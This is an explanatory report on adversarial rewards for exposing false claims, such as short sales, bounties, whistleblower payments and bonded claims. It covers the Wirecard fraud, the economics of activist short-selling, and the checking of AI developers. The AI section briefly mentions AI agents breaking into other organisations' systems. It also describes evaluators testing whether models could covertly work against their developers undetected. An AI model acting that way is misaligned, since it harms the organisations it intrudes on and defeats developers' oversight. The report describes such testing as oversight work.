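# Short sellers, bounties and other rewards for exposing false claims, and whether they could sustain checks on AI

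## What is an adversarial reward, and how does it differ from an audit?

An adversarial reward is a payment that a checker receives only if someone's claim is shown to be false or a system faulty. A short seller works for such a reward when they bet against a company's shares and then publish evidence that its accounts are wrong. So does a programmer who looks for security holes because a software firm has promised money for each one. These checkers choose their own targets, pay for their own searches, and earn nothing if the claim turns out to be true.

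Most checking is done by official checkers, meaning people with a formal duty to check. Companies hire auditors to examine their accounts, governments employ regulators, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) invite outside evaluators to test their models. An auditor earns the same fee whether or not the accounts are sound, and the company being audited usually pays it.

An official checker paid a fixed fee can look in places where a fault is unlikely, can often see documents that outsiders cannot, and can report that all is well. Silence from short sellers is much weaker evidence that all is well, since they may have looked and found nothing or may never have looked. But a fixed fee does not reward extra work. Suppose an auditor charges $100,000 and could spend another $10,000 of staff time investigating a doubtful invoice. The fee stays the same whatever the auditor finds, and a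 bad finding may lose the client. Professional duty, fear of lawsuits and concern for reputation all give the auditor reasons to investigate anyway, but they are not always enough. At Wirecard, a German payments company, both the auditor and the regulator missed a fraud.

### Four kinds of reward

Every adversarial reward needs a resolver to decide whether the checker has found a real fault. The resolver may be a court, a market, a panel or a vote.

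| Reward | Who pays | What triggers payment | Resolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sale | Other investors, through the share price | The price falls and the seller buys back below the sale price | The market |
| Bounty | Whoever offered the sum, often the maker of the product | Someone reports a fault that meets the stated rules | The offeror, or a panel it appoints |
| Whistleblower reward | The government, usually from money it collects from the wrongdoer | The report or lawsuit leads to a recovery or penalty | A court or a government agency |
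| Bonded claim | The maker of the claim, from a deposit | A challenger shows that the claim is false | A panel, vote or court agreed in advance |

Short selling means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back later at a lower price. Say an investor borrows 1,000 shares and sells them at $50 each, for $50,000. If the price drops to $30, the investor can buy back 1,000 shares for $30,000, which traders call covering, and return them to the lender. The profit is $20,000, minus the costs of borrowing and trading. If the price rises to $80, covering costs $80,000 and the investor loses $30,000 plus those costs. The investor can gain at most $50,000, if the shares become worthless, but the possible loss has no limit.

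An activist short seller takes a short position in a company and then publishes research against it, hoping that other investors will read it and sell. Many other investors sell short without telling anyone why.

The short sale fits the definition of an adversarial reward less neatly than the other entries in the table, because the seller profits when the price falls, whether or not the criticism is true. A short seller who publishes sound evidence can lose money if other investors ignore it. Short sellers can also profit by publishing false or misleading criticism that lowers the price, a practice called short-and-distort.

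A bounty is a sum offered in advance to anyone who reports a fault that meets stated rules. Loose rules attract bounty farming, in which people submit worthless, trivial or self-made faults to collect the money. But if the rules are tight, the offeror can refuse to pay for an embarrassing fault that nobody thought to list. The offeror often has a stake in that decision, since the same firm may have built the product, written the rules and set aside the money.

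Whistleblowers are usually insiders. Some report to an agency and wait for it to act. Others file a qui tam suit, in which a private person, called the relator, sues on the government's behalf and takes a share of any money recovered. Either way, the reward depends on an official process that may take years, and a whistleblower earns nothing for a true report about conduct that breaks no law.

In a bonded claim, the person making the claim puts up the prize. For example, a developer might state that its model will not give working instructions for a certain poison, deposit $100,000, and name a panel of chemists as judges. The first challenger to convince the panel that the claim is false takes the deposit. A developer who knows the claim is false has a reason not to make the deposit, so buyers can learn something from the offer even before anyone challenges it. How much they learn depends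 on the size of the deposit and on whether they trust the panel.

Journalists also expose false claims, but their incentives fall between those of an auditor and a short seller. A newspaper pays its reporters a salary even when a story comes to nothing. Exposing a major false claim brings a reporter reputation and perhaps a better job, but this reward is indirect and rarely in proportion to the money at stake. The newspaper pays for the search and risks a libel suit, while its rivals can repeat the story the next morning for almost nothing.

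### When a search pays

A person who works for an adversarial reward will search only if the expected payment exceeds the expected cost:

p × R > c + L

Here p is the chance of proving the fault, R is the reward, c is the cost of the search, and L is the expected legal cost. If a search costs $40,000 and has a 5% chance of provoking a lawsuit that would cost $200,000 to defend, L is $10,000 and c + L is $50,000. A checker with a one in five chance of proving the fault then needs a reward of more than $250,000 for the search to be worthwhile. At $300,000, the expected payment is $60,000 and the expected profit is $10,000. If the chance of proving the fault falls to one in ten, the expected payment drops to $30,000, and a checker who does this calculation won't search, even if the claim is false.

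p is the chance that the claim is false, multiplied by the chance that the search then finds the evidence and the chance that the resolver accepts it. If those chances are 50%, 50% and 80%, p is 20%. Better access to records can raise the second figure, and a slow or biased resolver lowers the third. The first depends on how many people cheat, so checkers who deter cheating can reduce their own income, because fewer of their searches succeed.

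The inequality applies to a checker who cares only about averages, but real checkers can go broke. If each search has a one-in-five chance of success, a checker who spends $200,000 on five independent searches has about a one-in-three chance of failing at all of them. So the work favours people with capital or another income to carry them through the failures.

The terms also differ a good deal between the four kinds of reward. A short seller partly sets R through the size of the bet. A short position of $1 million earns $300,000 if the shares fall by 30%, but if the position goes wrong, the trading loss adds to the cost of the search. A bounty hunter has to accept the R that the offeror sets. An insider may already have the evidence and so spend little on the search, but can lose a career by using it, and that loss also belongs on the right-hand side.

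Suppose a false claim will cost 10,000 investors $100 each, and a search costing $50,000 would expose it in time. The search would save them $1 million together, but no investor would spend $50,000 to save $100. Each does best if somebody else pays, because everyone can act on the error once it is public. Economists call this a free-rider problem, and it leads to too little checking even where the benefits far exceed the cost. An adversarial reward solves this by giving one person a private gain large enough to cover the search. A short seller makes that gain in the market, without asking anybody to contribute. A bounty for the public's benefit still needs funding, and the free-rider problem returns because each person who would benefit would rather others paid.

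### Who officially checks AI developers

In late 2026, most outside checking of AI developers happens by agreement with the developers. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that the outside teams apply their own methods. But under terms recorded in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), evaluators could publish independently only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their text.

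Evaluators also have little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the testing periods that laboratories and evaluators have reported. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, did most of its reported work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week and had two weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, examined two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 over eight days in April 2026.

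An evaluator can depend on a laboratory's goodwill without taking its money, because the laboratory controls access to the model. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them, as reported in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI rest entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on vendors that the companies select. This slightly overstates the case, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. The institute still relied on the developer for access, which by miclchen's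 account it got seven days before the launch.

In September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their laboratories. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four organisations, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes:

- Apollo Research will examine whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch it.
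- METR will run two assessments, of alignment (whether a model does as its developers intend) and of monitoring, on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it finds.

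Depending on the task, these assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of a model from different stages of training. This access gives them a far higher p and a far lower c in the inequality than any outsider could have. But OpenAI picked the assessors. It calls the work a first phase, with more "embedded engagements" to follow.

Government checkers face pressures too. The US federal government's AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department. On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press reported that staff at the centre, nominally an independent division, were answering informally to a White House office. The story, carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), described concerns about the centre's independence.

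California has started to regulate AI auditors through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 provides for a public registry of AI auditors, which does not exist yet. The statute, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), gives the state until 1 January 2029 to open the registry, and from that date bars unregistered people from selling or conducting the audits that the law covers. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated 18 September, brought the registry's deadline forward to 1 December 2027. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations", and the state must publish the criteria for joining it by 1 May 2027.

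CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that the state cannot expect industry "to simply grade its own homework". But Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out that audits remain voluntary under both AB 1405 and SB 813, and that a company which commissions one under SB 813 can cite it in court if someone sues over harm from its model. A company that buys an audit partly for its legal defence will presumably prefer a favourable one.

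AB 1405 is meant to counter that pull. Registered auditors may not seek a job with the company while they audit it, or take on an audit if they have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. The rule on financial interests probably also applies to auditors who would gain from finding faults. A short position in the company's shares would surely count as a disqualifying interest, and a fee that rose with the number of faults might too, so an auditor on California's register could hardly work for an adversarial reward at the same time.

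On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations from a panel of four experts who want the state to go further. They propose compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, against baseline standards set by the state, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters reported that they also suggest the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself instead of letting AI companies hire them. That would directly address the soft pressure Saurous described. None of the recommendations is law, and legislators can't introduce bills until they return on 7 December.

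Illinois has already passed a law requiring audits of large AI developers. Under Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, these developers must retain independent third parties every year from 1 January 2028 to audit their compliance. The requirement applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. The public will see redacted summaries. The full reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The law shares a weakness with company audits, because the developer still hires the auditor.

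From 1 January 2027, the same Act prohibits developers from making material misstatements about catastrophic risk, and a year later it bans retaliation against whistleblowers. The ban reduces what an insider stands to lose by speaking up, which is one way to shift the inequality in favor of disclosure. But only the attorney general can enforce the Act in civil court, so an outsider who can prove that a developer's safety statement is false cannot sue under it.

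## How was Wirecard's fraud exposed after its auditor and regulator had missed it?

Wirecard processed card payments for shops and websites. In September 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's biggest listed companies. On 25 June 2020 it filed for insolvency, three days after announcing that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. EY, one of the world's largest accounting firms, had audited its books for ten years, and some investors had distrusted those books for even longer. Their warnings did Wirecard no lasting damage until insiders leaked documents to the *Financial Times* (FT), whose articles led Wirecard's supervisory board to order a special audit. Proof finally came when the banks that supposedly held the money told EY that the confirmations of the deposits were forgeries.

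### How the fraud worked

A company needs a licence to process card payments for merchants. Wirecard had one in Europe through its own bank, and said that elsewhere it relied on partner firms, an arrangement the industry calls third-party acquiring. The three largest partners were in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, according to the *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator.

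On paper, Wirecard referred merchants to these partners, who processed the payments and kept a commission. Wirecard counted the merchant's whole fee as its own revenue and the partner's commission as a cost. So if a merchant paid €3 in fees and the partner kept €1, Wirecard booked €3 of revenue and €1 of cost, and the partner owed it €2.

Ordinarily the partner would pay that €2 into Wirecard's bank account, where an auditor could find it. But Wirecard had promised to cover the partners' losses, for instance from reversed card payments. As security for this promise, most of the money supposedly went into escrow accounts managed by a trustee. Invented profits could then appear on Wirecard's balance sheet as invented cash. KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020) notes that the escrow deposits had grown roughly in step with the revenue from the partners.

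A statement sent directly by the bank would have exposed the fraud. KPMG could trace €85 million that partners had paid into accounts at Wirecard's own bank between 2016 and 2018. About €1 billion more was supposedly in escrow, but for that KPMG had only balance confirmations from the trustee. Checking them required a reply from the bank, but no special knowledge of the payments business. A short seller couldn't get that reply because banks don't discuss a client's account with strangers, but an auditor could insist on it because it can refuse to sign the accounts.

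### The early critics

In 2008 a group of German investors argued that Wirecard's accounting was patchy and that it handled more payments for gambling and pornography than it admitted. Wirecard blamed the investors for a fall in its share price, and BaFin, the German financial regulator, investigated them. Two received suspended prison sentences for market manipulation, according to Brown's *Reckoning begins for BaFin after it pursued Wirecard foes, not fraudsters*.

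From April 2015, a Financial Times blog ran a series called "House of Wirecard", which questioned how Wirecard accounted for its partners. The series also looked at an Indian payments business that Wirecard had agreed to buy for more than €300 million. The newspaper later reported that a fund in Mauritius had bought the main part of that business for $37 million six weeks before Wirecard's purchase.

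In February 2016, two British short sellers, Matthew Earl and Fraser Perring, published a 101-page report under the name Zatarra Research. It accused Wirecard of fraud, money laundering and evading American restrictions on online gambling. The shares fell by a quarter. But Zatarra's money-laundering evidence came mainly from 2006 to 2010, and its main charges, as ESMA summarises them, did not include the invented escrow cash. Zatarra had never published research before. An unknown publisher that profits from a falling share price looks to a regulator much like someone running a short-and-distort scheme, so BaFin had some reason to look into Earl and Perring.

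BaFin had at least as much reason to look into Wirecard. Perring told Brown that he had contacted BaFin more than 30 times and that the regulator ignored everything he said. BaFin advised prosecutors in Munich to open a criminal investigation of more than 30 of Wirecard's critics. In December 2016 Perring's lawyers wrote to BaFin alleging that people acting for Wirecard had broken into his house, and that men had held him in his car, one of whom said he had a gun. BaFin replied that it could not help. Anyone deciding whether to search Wirecard's accounts now had to include possible prosecution in the expected legal cost, L in the inequality above.

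In Germany, a separate body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), was responsible for examining suspicious accounts first. It was already examining Wirecard's 2014 accounts, which it had picked by rotation, when Zatarra published. In September 2016 a whistleblower complained to FREP that the group's accounts showed large sums owed to and by Wirecard, but that matching sums seemed to be missing from the subsidiaries' books. FREP closed the examination that December without finding an error, and it did not select Wirecard's accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017.

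ESMA later concluded that the press reports should have prompted another examination. It did not blame a lack of skill. FREP's examiners had more than 20 years' experience on average, and ESMA thought both FREP and BaFin had enough staff.

### Singapore and the short-selling ban

On 30 January 2019 the FT reported that a Wirecard executive in Singapore was suspected of using forged and backdated contracts. An insider had given the paper internal documents, including a preliminary report by Rajah & Tann, a law firm Wirecard had hired to investigate. The lawyers wrote that they had found evidence of serious forgery or false accounting. Wirecard's market value fell from €20.7 billion the day before the article to €11.7 billion on 8 February, according to The Economist's *Germany's regulator bans short-selling in Wirecard*.

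BaFin opened an investigation into market manipulation on 1 February. Two weeks later it asked FREP to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018. But on 18 February it also banned investors from opening or increasing short positions in Wirecard, the first time it had protected a single company in this way. The ban ended on 18 April, according to BaFin's *Wirecard AG* (2019). ESMA, which had to give an opinion, called the measure appropriate and proportionate (Nikolova, *ESMA agrees with German regulator to introduce short selling ban on Wirecard*, 2019).

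The shares rose 13.1% that day, to €113, according to DW's *Germany bans short selling of Wirecard stock* (2019). Short sellers lost an estimated $450 million in two days, according to the analytics firm S3 Partners, cited in Celarier's *Ban on Wirecard Short Sales Cost Short Sellers $450 Million* (2019). These were mark-to-market losses, meaning what the sellers would have lost by covering at the new price. The ban exempted existing positions, so nobody had to cover, according to Simmons & Simmons' *BaFin publishes short selling ban in Wirecard AG* (2019). Sellers who could hold their positions until the insolvency recovered their losses and made much more. But the insolvency was sixteen months away, and a fund may not be able to wait that long if its clients or lenders lose patience.

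EU law lets a national regulator restrict short selling when events seriously threaten market confidence, provided that the measure is necessary and does not do disproportionate harm to the market. BaFin argued that Wirecard's share price had caused "massive uncertainties" on the financial markets. Its spokesperson later gave Brown four reasons for the ban:

- large and growing short positions
- a sharp fall in the share price
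- high volatility
- specific hints that short sellers were coordinating attacks to manipulate the price

The spokesperson added that BaFin had not been trying to judge the accusations or to shield one company.

Most of these signs also appear when short sellers have found a real fraud. They build up positions, the evidence comes out, the price drops, and trading becomes volatile. Only the suspicion of manipulation could separate a dishonest attack from an honest one, and even that is weak evidence of whether the company's accounts are sound. The Economist argued at the time that betting against a company suspected of false accounting was a sign of a working market. A Frankfurt court rejected an investor's emergency challenge to the short-selling ban, as Gulf News' *German regulator ends controversial ban on Wirecard short sales* reported, so the ban ran its full course.

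BaFin and the prosecutors also looked into whether an FT journalist had tipped somebody off before an article appeared, an allegation that the paper called "baseless and false". On 10 April 2019 BaFin filed a criminal complaint against several market participants and two journalists. After Wirecard collapsed, a BaFin spokesperson denied that the complaint had been a mistake, saying that the law obliges BaFin to report any suspicion of a crime. Even a proven tip-off would not have made the article false, although regulators do need to pursue such tip-offs because they would let a trader profit from news before others could read it.

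Wirecard, meanwhile, announced that Rajah & Tann had finished its work and had found errors of €1.5 million in revenue for 2017, when the group reported €1.5 billion. The lawyers also thought that some employees in Singapore might face criminal liability. The affair had wiped €9 billion off the company's value, but the sums involved were tiny. The main fraud was in the partner business.

### The documents about the partners

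On 29 March 2019 the FT questioned whether the partners' revenues and clients existed. Reporters had visited the partners' addresses in Dubai and the Philippines and found very small offices or none at all. On 24 April the paper published figures from an internal spreadsheet showing that the three partners had accounted for €541 million of revenue in 2016, just over half the group's total, and for 95% of its profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. The next day Wirecard published its 2018 accounts with an unqualified opinion from EY, meaning the auditor had no reservations.

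The article of 15 October 2019 was harder to dismiss. The FT had obtained and checked a list of 34 clients whose payments had supposedly gone through Al Alam, the partner in Dubai. Eight had gone out of business before the period in which Wirecard recorded their payments, and another 15 told the paper that they had never heard of Al Alam. Anyone could have made those calls, but they would have needed the list to know whom to call.

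Six days later Wirecard's boards appointed KPMG, a rival of EY, to investigate. FREP, which had been examining Wirecard since February, decided to wait for the result. It had extended its examination to the partner business only at the end of October, which ESMA judged too late.

### What KPMG could not find

KPMG worked on the case for almost six months. Wirecard delivered some documents months late and repeatedly put off interviews with key staff. Nearly everything KPMG received was an electronic copy that it could not authenticate. The trustee had ended its contract with Wirecard in late 2019 and no longer answered the company's questions. Wirecard told KPMG that its quarterly meetings with the partners had no formal minutes before 2018. But on 23 April 2020, four days before the date of the report, EY supplied minutes for 2016 and 2017.

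KPMG concluded that it could not say whether the partner revenues for 2016 to 2018 existed. Wirecard had tried to reassure KPMG with more than 200 million transaction records from December 2019. KPMG had not finished analysing these records, but so far it had no significant doubts that they were authentic. Yet Markus Födisch, the presiding judge in the later criminal trial, said in September 2026 that the court had found no indication that the partner business was real, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. If he is right, a single bank statement would have been more informative to KPMG than this large and plausible set of data.

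On the morning of 28 April 2020, Wirecard (2020) announced that KPMG had not identified incriminating evidence of false accounting, without explaining why. The NZ Herald reported that Markus Braun, the chief executive, told journalists there was no reason for "even the faintest doubts" about the account balances. A few days later, in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), Wirecard maintained that the partner revenues had met the standard of an annual audit, citing confirmations from partners and trustees. But Wirecard had published KPMG's report, so anyone could compare it with the company's version. BaFin opened an investigation into Wirecard's statements on 29 April and filed a criminal complaint in June.

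EY was by then auditing the 2019 accounts. On 16 June it told Wirecard that, according to the banks named as holding the escrow money, the confirmations for €1.9 billion were forged. KPMG's report had probably made it much harder for EY to accept another set of papers from a trustee. Wirecard conceded on 22 June that the money probably did not exist, and was insolvent by the end of the week.

### Who had a reason to look

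| | What they knew | Who paid them | What they risked |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY | The contracts, the partners' statements and balance confirmations | Wirecard | Losing the client by objecting, or lawsuits and its reputation by signing |
| BaFin | Press reports and complaints from short sellers | For accounting enforcement, a levy on listed companies | Public criticism, whichever side it took |
| ESMA | In February 2019, the fall in the price and BaFin's case for a ban | An EU body with salaried staff | Little |
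| Short sellers | Company filings and what they could find from outside | Nobody, unless the price fell | Trading losses and prosecution |
| The FT | Leaked documents and its own enquiries | The paper pays its reporters a salary | A lawsuit, and a criminal inquiry into its journalists |
| The Singapore insider | The law firm's preliminary findings | Nobody, as far as ESMA's account goes | Job and legal action |
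| KPMG | Whatever Wirecard handed over, and interviews with partners | Wirecard, through its supervisory board | Its reputation, if it cleared false accounts |

Short sellers, who often get the credit for catching the fraud that the authorities missed, said years before Wirecard collapsed that something was wrong. John Hempton, an Australian fund manager, bet against the company for roughly a decade. But short sellers worked from outside, and a company can answer an outsider's suspicion with a denial and new audited accounts. Wirecard's reported revenue almost doubled between 2016 and 2018, after Zatarra's report.

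The decisive evidence came from people who were not trying to earn a reward for exposing Wirecard. Insiders copied the documents, salaried reporters checked them, and two accounting firms paid by Wirecard asked for the bank records. Larger rewards would have drawn more critics into the search, but probably would not have been enough, because no critic could have forced a bank in Asia to answer a request for records.

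EY's failure is harder to explain by money alone than that of the auditor in the previous section, who saved $10,000 by ignoring a doubtful invoice. Sending a request to a bank costs almost nothing. Yet even after inspecting documents at EY's offices, KPMG had no bank statements for the escrow accounts from 2016 to 2018. EY may have feared a quarrel with its client, or it may have trusted a trustee's signature. A reward for finding faults might have overcome the fear, but it would have done less if EY trusted the signature, since an auditor who believes the money is there expects to find no faults.

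### The aftermath

In July 2020, FREP told Germany's audit oversight body that Wirecard's auditors might have breached their professional duties. The Munich Regional Court later declared Wirecard's 2017 and 2018 accounts void because they materially overstated the company's assets. According to BTW Media, the court did not need to decide whether particular bank confirmations were forged.

ESMA criticised BaFin as well. Some members of the BaFin team that polices market abuse had traded Wirecard securities, and BaFin did not know which shares its employees held. BaFin had also reported to the finance ministry so often, and in such detail, that ESMA saw a heightened risk of political influence, though it found no concrete evidence of any. BaFin acknowledged "structural deficiencies" in the two-stage system it shared with FREP and said the system seemed too slow for a crisis.

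ESMA's review faulted both German bodies for neglecting press reports, so BETTER FINANCE (2020), an investors' group, was not quite right to complain that ESMA had not looked at how the supervisor handled the FT's warnings. But the review covered only financial reporting and did not assess the short-selling ban, which ESMA itself had endorsed.

Braun has been in custody since July 2020 and on trial in Munich since December 2022. Prosecutors accuse him and two other former managers of inventing revenue to deceive the banks that lent to Wirecard, and put the damage at €3 billion. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran the business in Dubai, has largely confirmed the charges, while the former chief accountant denies taking part. Braun says that the partner business was real and that others, led by the fugitive executive Jan Marsalek, stole the proceeds without his knowledge. Söller writes in *Wirecard-Prozess*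 that Braun's lawyer also bases part of the defence on the failures of EY and BaFin. Söller expects a sentence of twelve to fifteen years.

The court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, though Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* reported in early December that the date could be postponed again. The insolvency administrator has still found no trace of the missing money, which cash.ch's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* puts at €1.7 billion rather than the €1.9 billion Wirecard announced. About 50,000 shareholders will probably get nothing, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026).

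## How does an activist short seller make money from exposing a false claim?

Some investors bet against Wirecard for years before it collapsed, but few funds can wait that long. Activist short sellers publish their evidence to shorten the wait. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* (Ljungqvist and Qian, 2016) describes this as a strategy for small investors, who persuade a company's shareholders to do the selling for them.

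### The steps of a campaign

On 31 January 2020 Muddy Waters, an American activist short seller, posted on Twitter an anonymous 89-page report claiming that Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain with more than 4,500 stores, had falsified its accounts. Muddy Waters announced at the same time that it had bet against Luckin's shares. In April Luckin admitted that its 2019 sales figures were false, and the shares fell 80%, as Molk and Partnoy recount in *The Long-Term Effects of Short Selling and Negative Activism* (2022).

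Most targets are less famous. *Responding to Activist Short Sellers* (Brendel and Ryans, 2021) covers 351 reports that 25 short sellers published on US-listed companies between 1996 and 2018. The median target was worth $531 million, and on average the targets' shares had beaten the market over the 90 days before the report. Targets were more likely than other listed companies to have their headquarters abroad, to have gone public recently, and to show accounting patterns that often accompany manipulated earnings.

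Reading a company's filings is cheap, but any other investor can read them too. Just over half of the reports contained evidence from other sources, typically private investigators or documents filed with foreign regulators.

An analyst with little capital can take the finished research to a hedge fund, which trades on it and pays the analyst part of the profit. The fund borrows shares through a broker, deposits collateral, and pays a fee until it returns them. It has to sell the borrowed shares gradually, because heavy selling would push the price down before it had finished. The report comes out after the fund has built its position.

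Short sellers often start covering as soon as they publish. Muddy Waters tells readers that it intends to begin covering most of its position, "possibly all", at that point, according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*. A short seller who covers early gives up the profit from any later fall in the share price, but stops paying the borrowing fee and may get out before the company replies. Such a short seller can also profit before anybody knows whether the report is right.

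### One campaign in numbers

Suppose a fund shorts 200,000 shares at $25, a position of $5 million. It holds the position for two months at a borrowing fee of 12% a year, which comes to $100,000. The research costs $150,000, and the fund sets aside $200,000 for lawyers.

| | Price falls 20% | Price falls 7% | Price rises 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss on the shares | +$1,000,000 | +$350,000 | −$2,000,000 |
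| Borrowing fee | −$100,000 | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Research | −$150,000 | −$150,000 | −$150,000 |
| Legal reserve | −$200,000 | −$200,000 | −$200,000 |
| Result | +$550,000 | −$100,000 | −$2,450,000 |

If the fund spends its whole legal reserve, it needs a 9% fall in the share price to break even. With a 7% fall, which is about average for a campaign, the fund makes $100,000 if nobody sues and loses money if someone does. In the first case, an analyst who brought the idea to the fund for a fifth of the profit would get $110,000.

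The loss in the last column could be much larger. If the price tripled to $75, the fund would lose $10 million on the shares, twice the value of the original position.

A larger position helps because the research costs the same whatever its size. A $20 million position would make $650,000 from a 7% fall, after all costs, including the larger borrowing fee. But $20 million is almost 4% of a company worth $531 million, and the fund might not be able to borrow that many shares.

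The fund could instead buy put options, which give it the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a set date. If it pays $400,000 for them, it can't lose more than that on the trade. But it loses the whole amount if the price doesn't fall until after the options expire.

### Do the prices stay down?

Researchers usually measure a target's shares against the market, so that general rises and falls don't distort the result. Molk and Partnoy collected 825 reports on 573 companies from 2009 to 2016 and found an average fall of 7% between the day before publication and the day after. Appel, Bulka and Fos, in *Active Short Selling by Hedge Funds*, found about the same average fall in 252 hedge-fund campaigns. Brendel and Ryans found an average fall of 4% and a median of 6%. The 124 campaigns that Ljungqvist and Qian studied, from 2006 to 2011, took $14.8 billion off the targets' combined value,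 or about $120 million each.

On average, a target's share price doesn't recover once investors have had time to check the report, as it should if most reports were misleading. *Negative Activism* (Bliss, Molk and Partnoy, 2020) found that targets were 22% behind the market a year after publication. Molk and Partnoy (2021) put the average fall after four years at more than 20%. *Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds* (2026), a later version of the paper by Appel and his colleagues, found no evidence that the funds' public statements were manipulative.

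The median target in Brendel and Ryans' sample also did badly, trailing the market by 41% over the year after the first few days. About a quarter of the targets beat the market over that year. The median matters because a few collapses can pull down the average even when most of the bets fail. The investment research site CXO Advisory raised this possibility when it summarised a study of short sellers' targets.

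A lasting fall in the share price doesn't prove that a report was right, since a report can scare off lenders and customers even if it is wrong. Molk and Partnoy concede that their evidence fits both explanations. They also suspect that their sample makes short sellers look better than they are, because short sellers probably choose to publicize their better bets.

The later actions of regulators and exchanges are more direct evidence. In Brendel and Ryans' sample, 25% of targets later lost their stock-exchange listing and 15% restated their accounts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought accounting enforcement actions against 6%, although 54% of the reports had alleged fraud. The SEC weighs the cost of a case before opening one, so this gap doesn't mean that most of the allegations were false. It brought hardly any such actions against similar companies that no short seller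 had targeted, which suggests that short sellers choose their targets well. The delistings are weaker evidence, because the similar companies also left the exchanges at a rate of 1–2% a month.

### How companies reply

Companies replied to only 31% of the reports, usually with a denial. Some gave investors more information. Six percent of reports led to a lawsuit or the threat of one, and 4% led to an internal investigation by outside lawyers. No company in the sample simply admitted that the report was right. The head of Let's Gowex, a wifi company outside the sample, did confess immediately after a report by Gotham City Research in 2014.

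Brendel and Ryans suggest that companies stay silent when a report is unfounded. Shares in the silent companies didn't fall on average over the first three days, while shares in those that replied fell 14%. But after a year the silent companies were down 31% and the others 36%. The market's first reaction is therefore a poor guide to which reports companies can safely ignore. A short seller who closed their positions after three days would have earned nothing, on average, from the silent companies.

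A company's denial can help its share price recover even when the critic is partly right. In August 2019 the analyst Harry Markopolos accused General Electric of accounting fraud, and its shares fell 11% that day. The company denied the accusation and the price recovered. The SEC later found violations related to issues he had raised, and in December 2020 the company agreed to pay a $200 million penalty. A short seller who kept a position open until the SEC acted could have missed the profit.

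Lawyers disagree about whether companies should fight back. Paul Hastings' *Key takeaways for public companies facing short seller reports* (2025) notes that aggressive tactics have led some short sellers to delete or retract a report. Ning Chiu, a partner at Davis Polk, argues in the firm's *Ning Chiu discusses board reactions to short sellers with Agenda* that a defamation suit is not a viable way to stop an attack, and that companies often do better to wait.

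The share prices of companies that fight back support Chiu's view. An analysis published by Hedge Fund Alpha found that 24 of 906 targeted companies sued, and that by August 2025 none of the 24 had caught up with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In *Go Down Fighting*, Lamont found very low returns over the following year at 266 companies that had threatened, accused or taken action against short sellers. Companies in the deepest trouble may be the most likely to sue, so these figures don't show that suing made things worse. A lawsuit can also achieve its purpose even if the share price doesn't recover. Brendel and Ryans point out that a company may sue over an accurate report as a bluff, hoping that the short seller will withdraw it rather than pay to defend it.

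### Why the business is fragile

A short position gets larger as it loses money, unlike an ordinary shareholding, which shrinks. When the price rises, buying back the shares costs more and the broker demands more collateral. Short sellers who can't supply it must buy back the shares, which pushes the price up further. In early 2021, small investors organising on Reddit bought shares that hedge funds had shorted, including those of the retailer GameStop, and drove some prices up by hundreds of per cent within days. The funds lost billions of dollars.

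Slower losses can be as hard to bear. The short seller James Chanos's firm, Kynikos Associates, bet against the coffee company Keurig Green Mountain, but the bet didn't begin to pay off for about a year. Seven months later, a takeover offer wiped out much of the gain. During such a wait, the lender can ask for its shares back or raise the fee, and the short seller's investors can withdraw their money.

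That money has become harder to raise since June 2026, when a jury convicted the activist short seller Andrew Left of securities fraud. Some investors told Institutional Investor they would wait for his appeal before deciding whether to keep backing activist short sellers.

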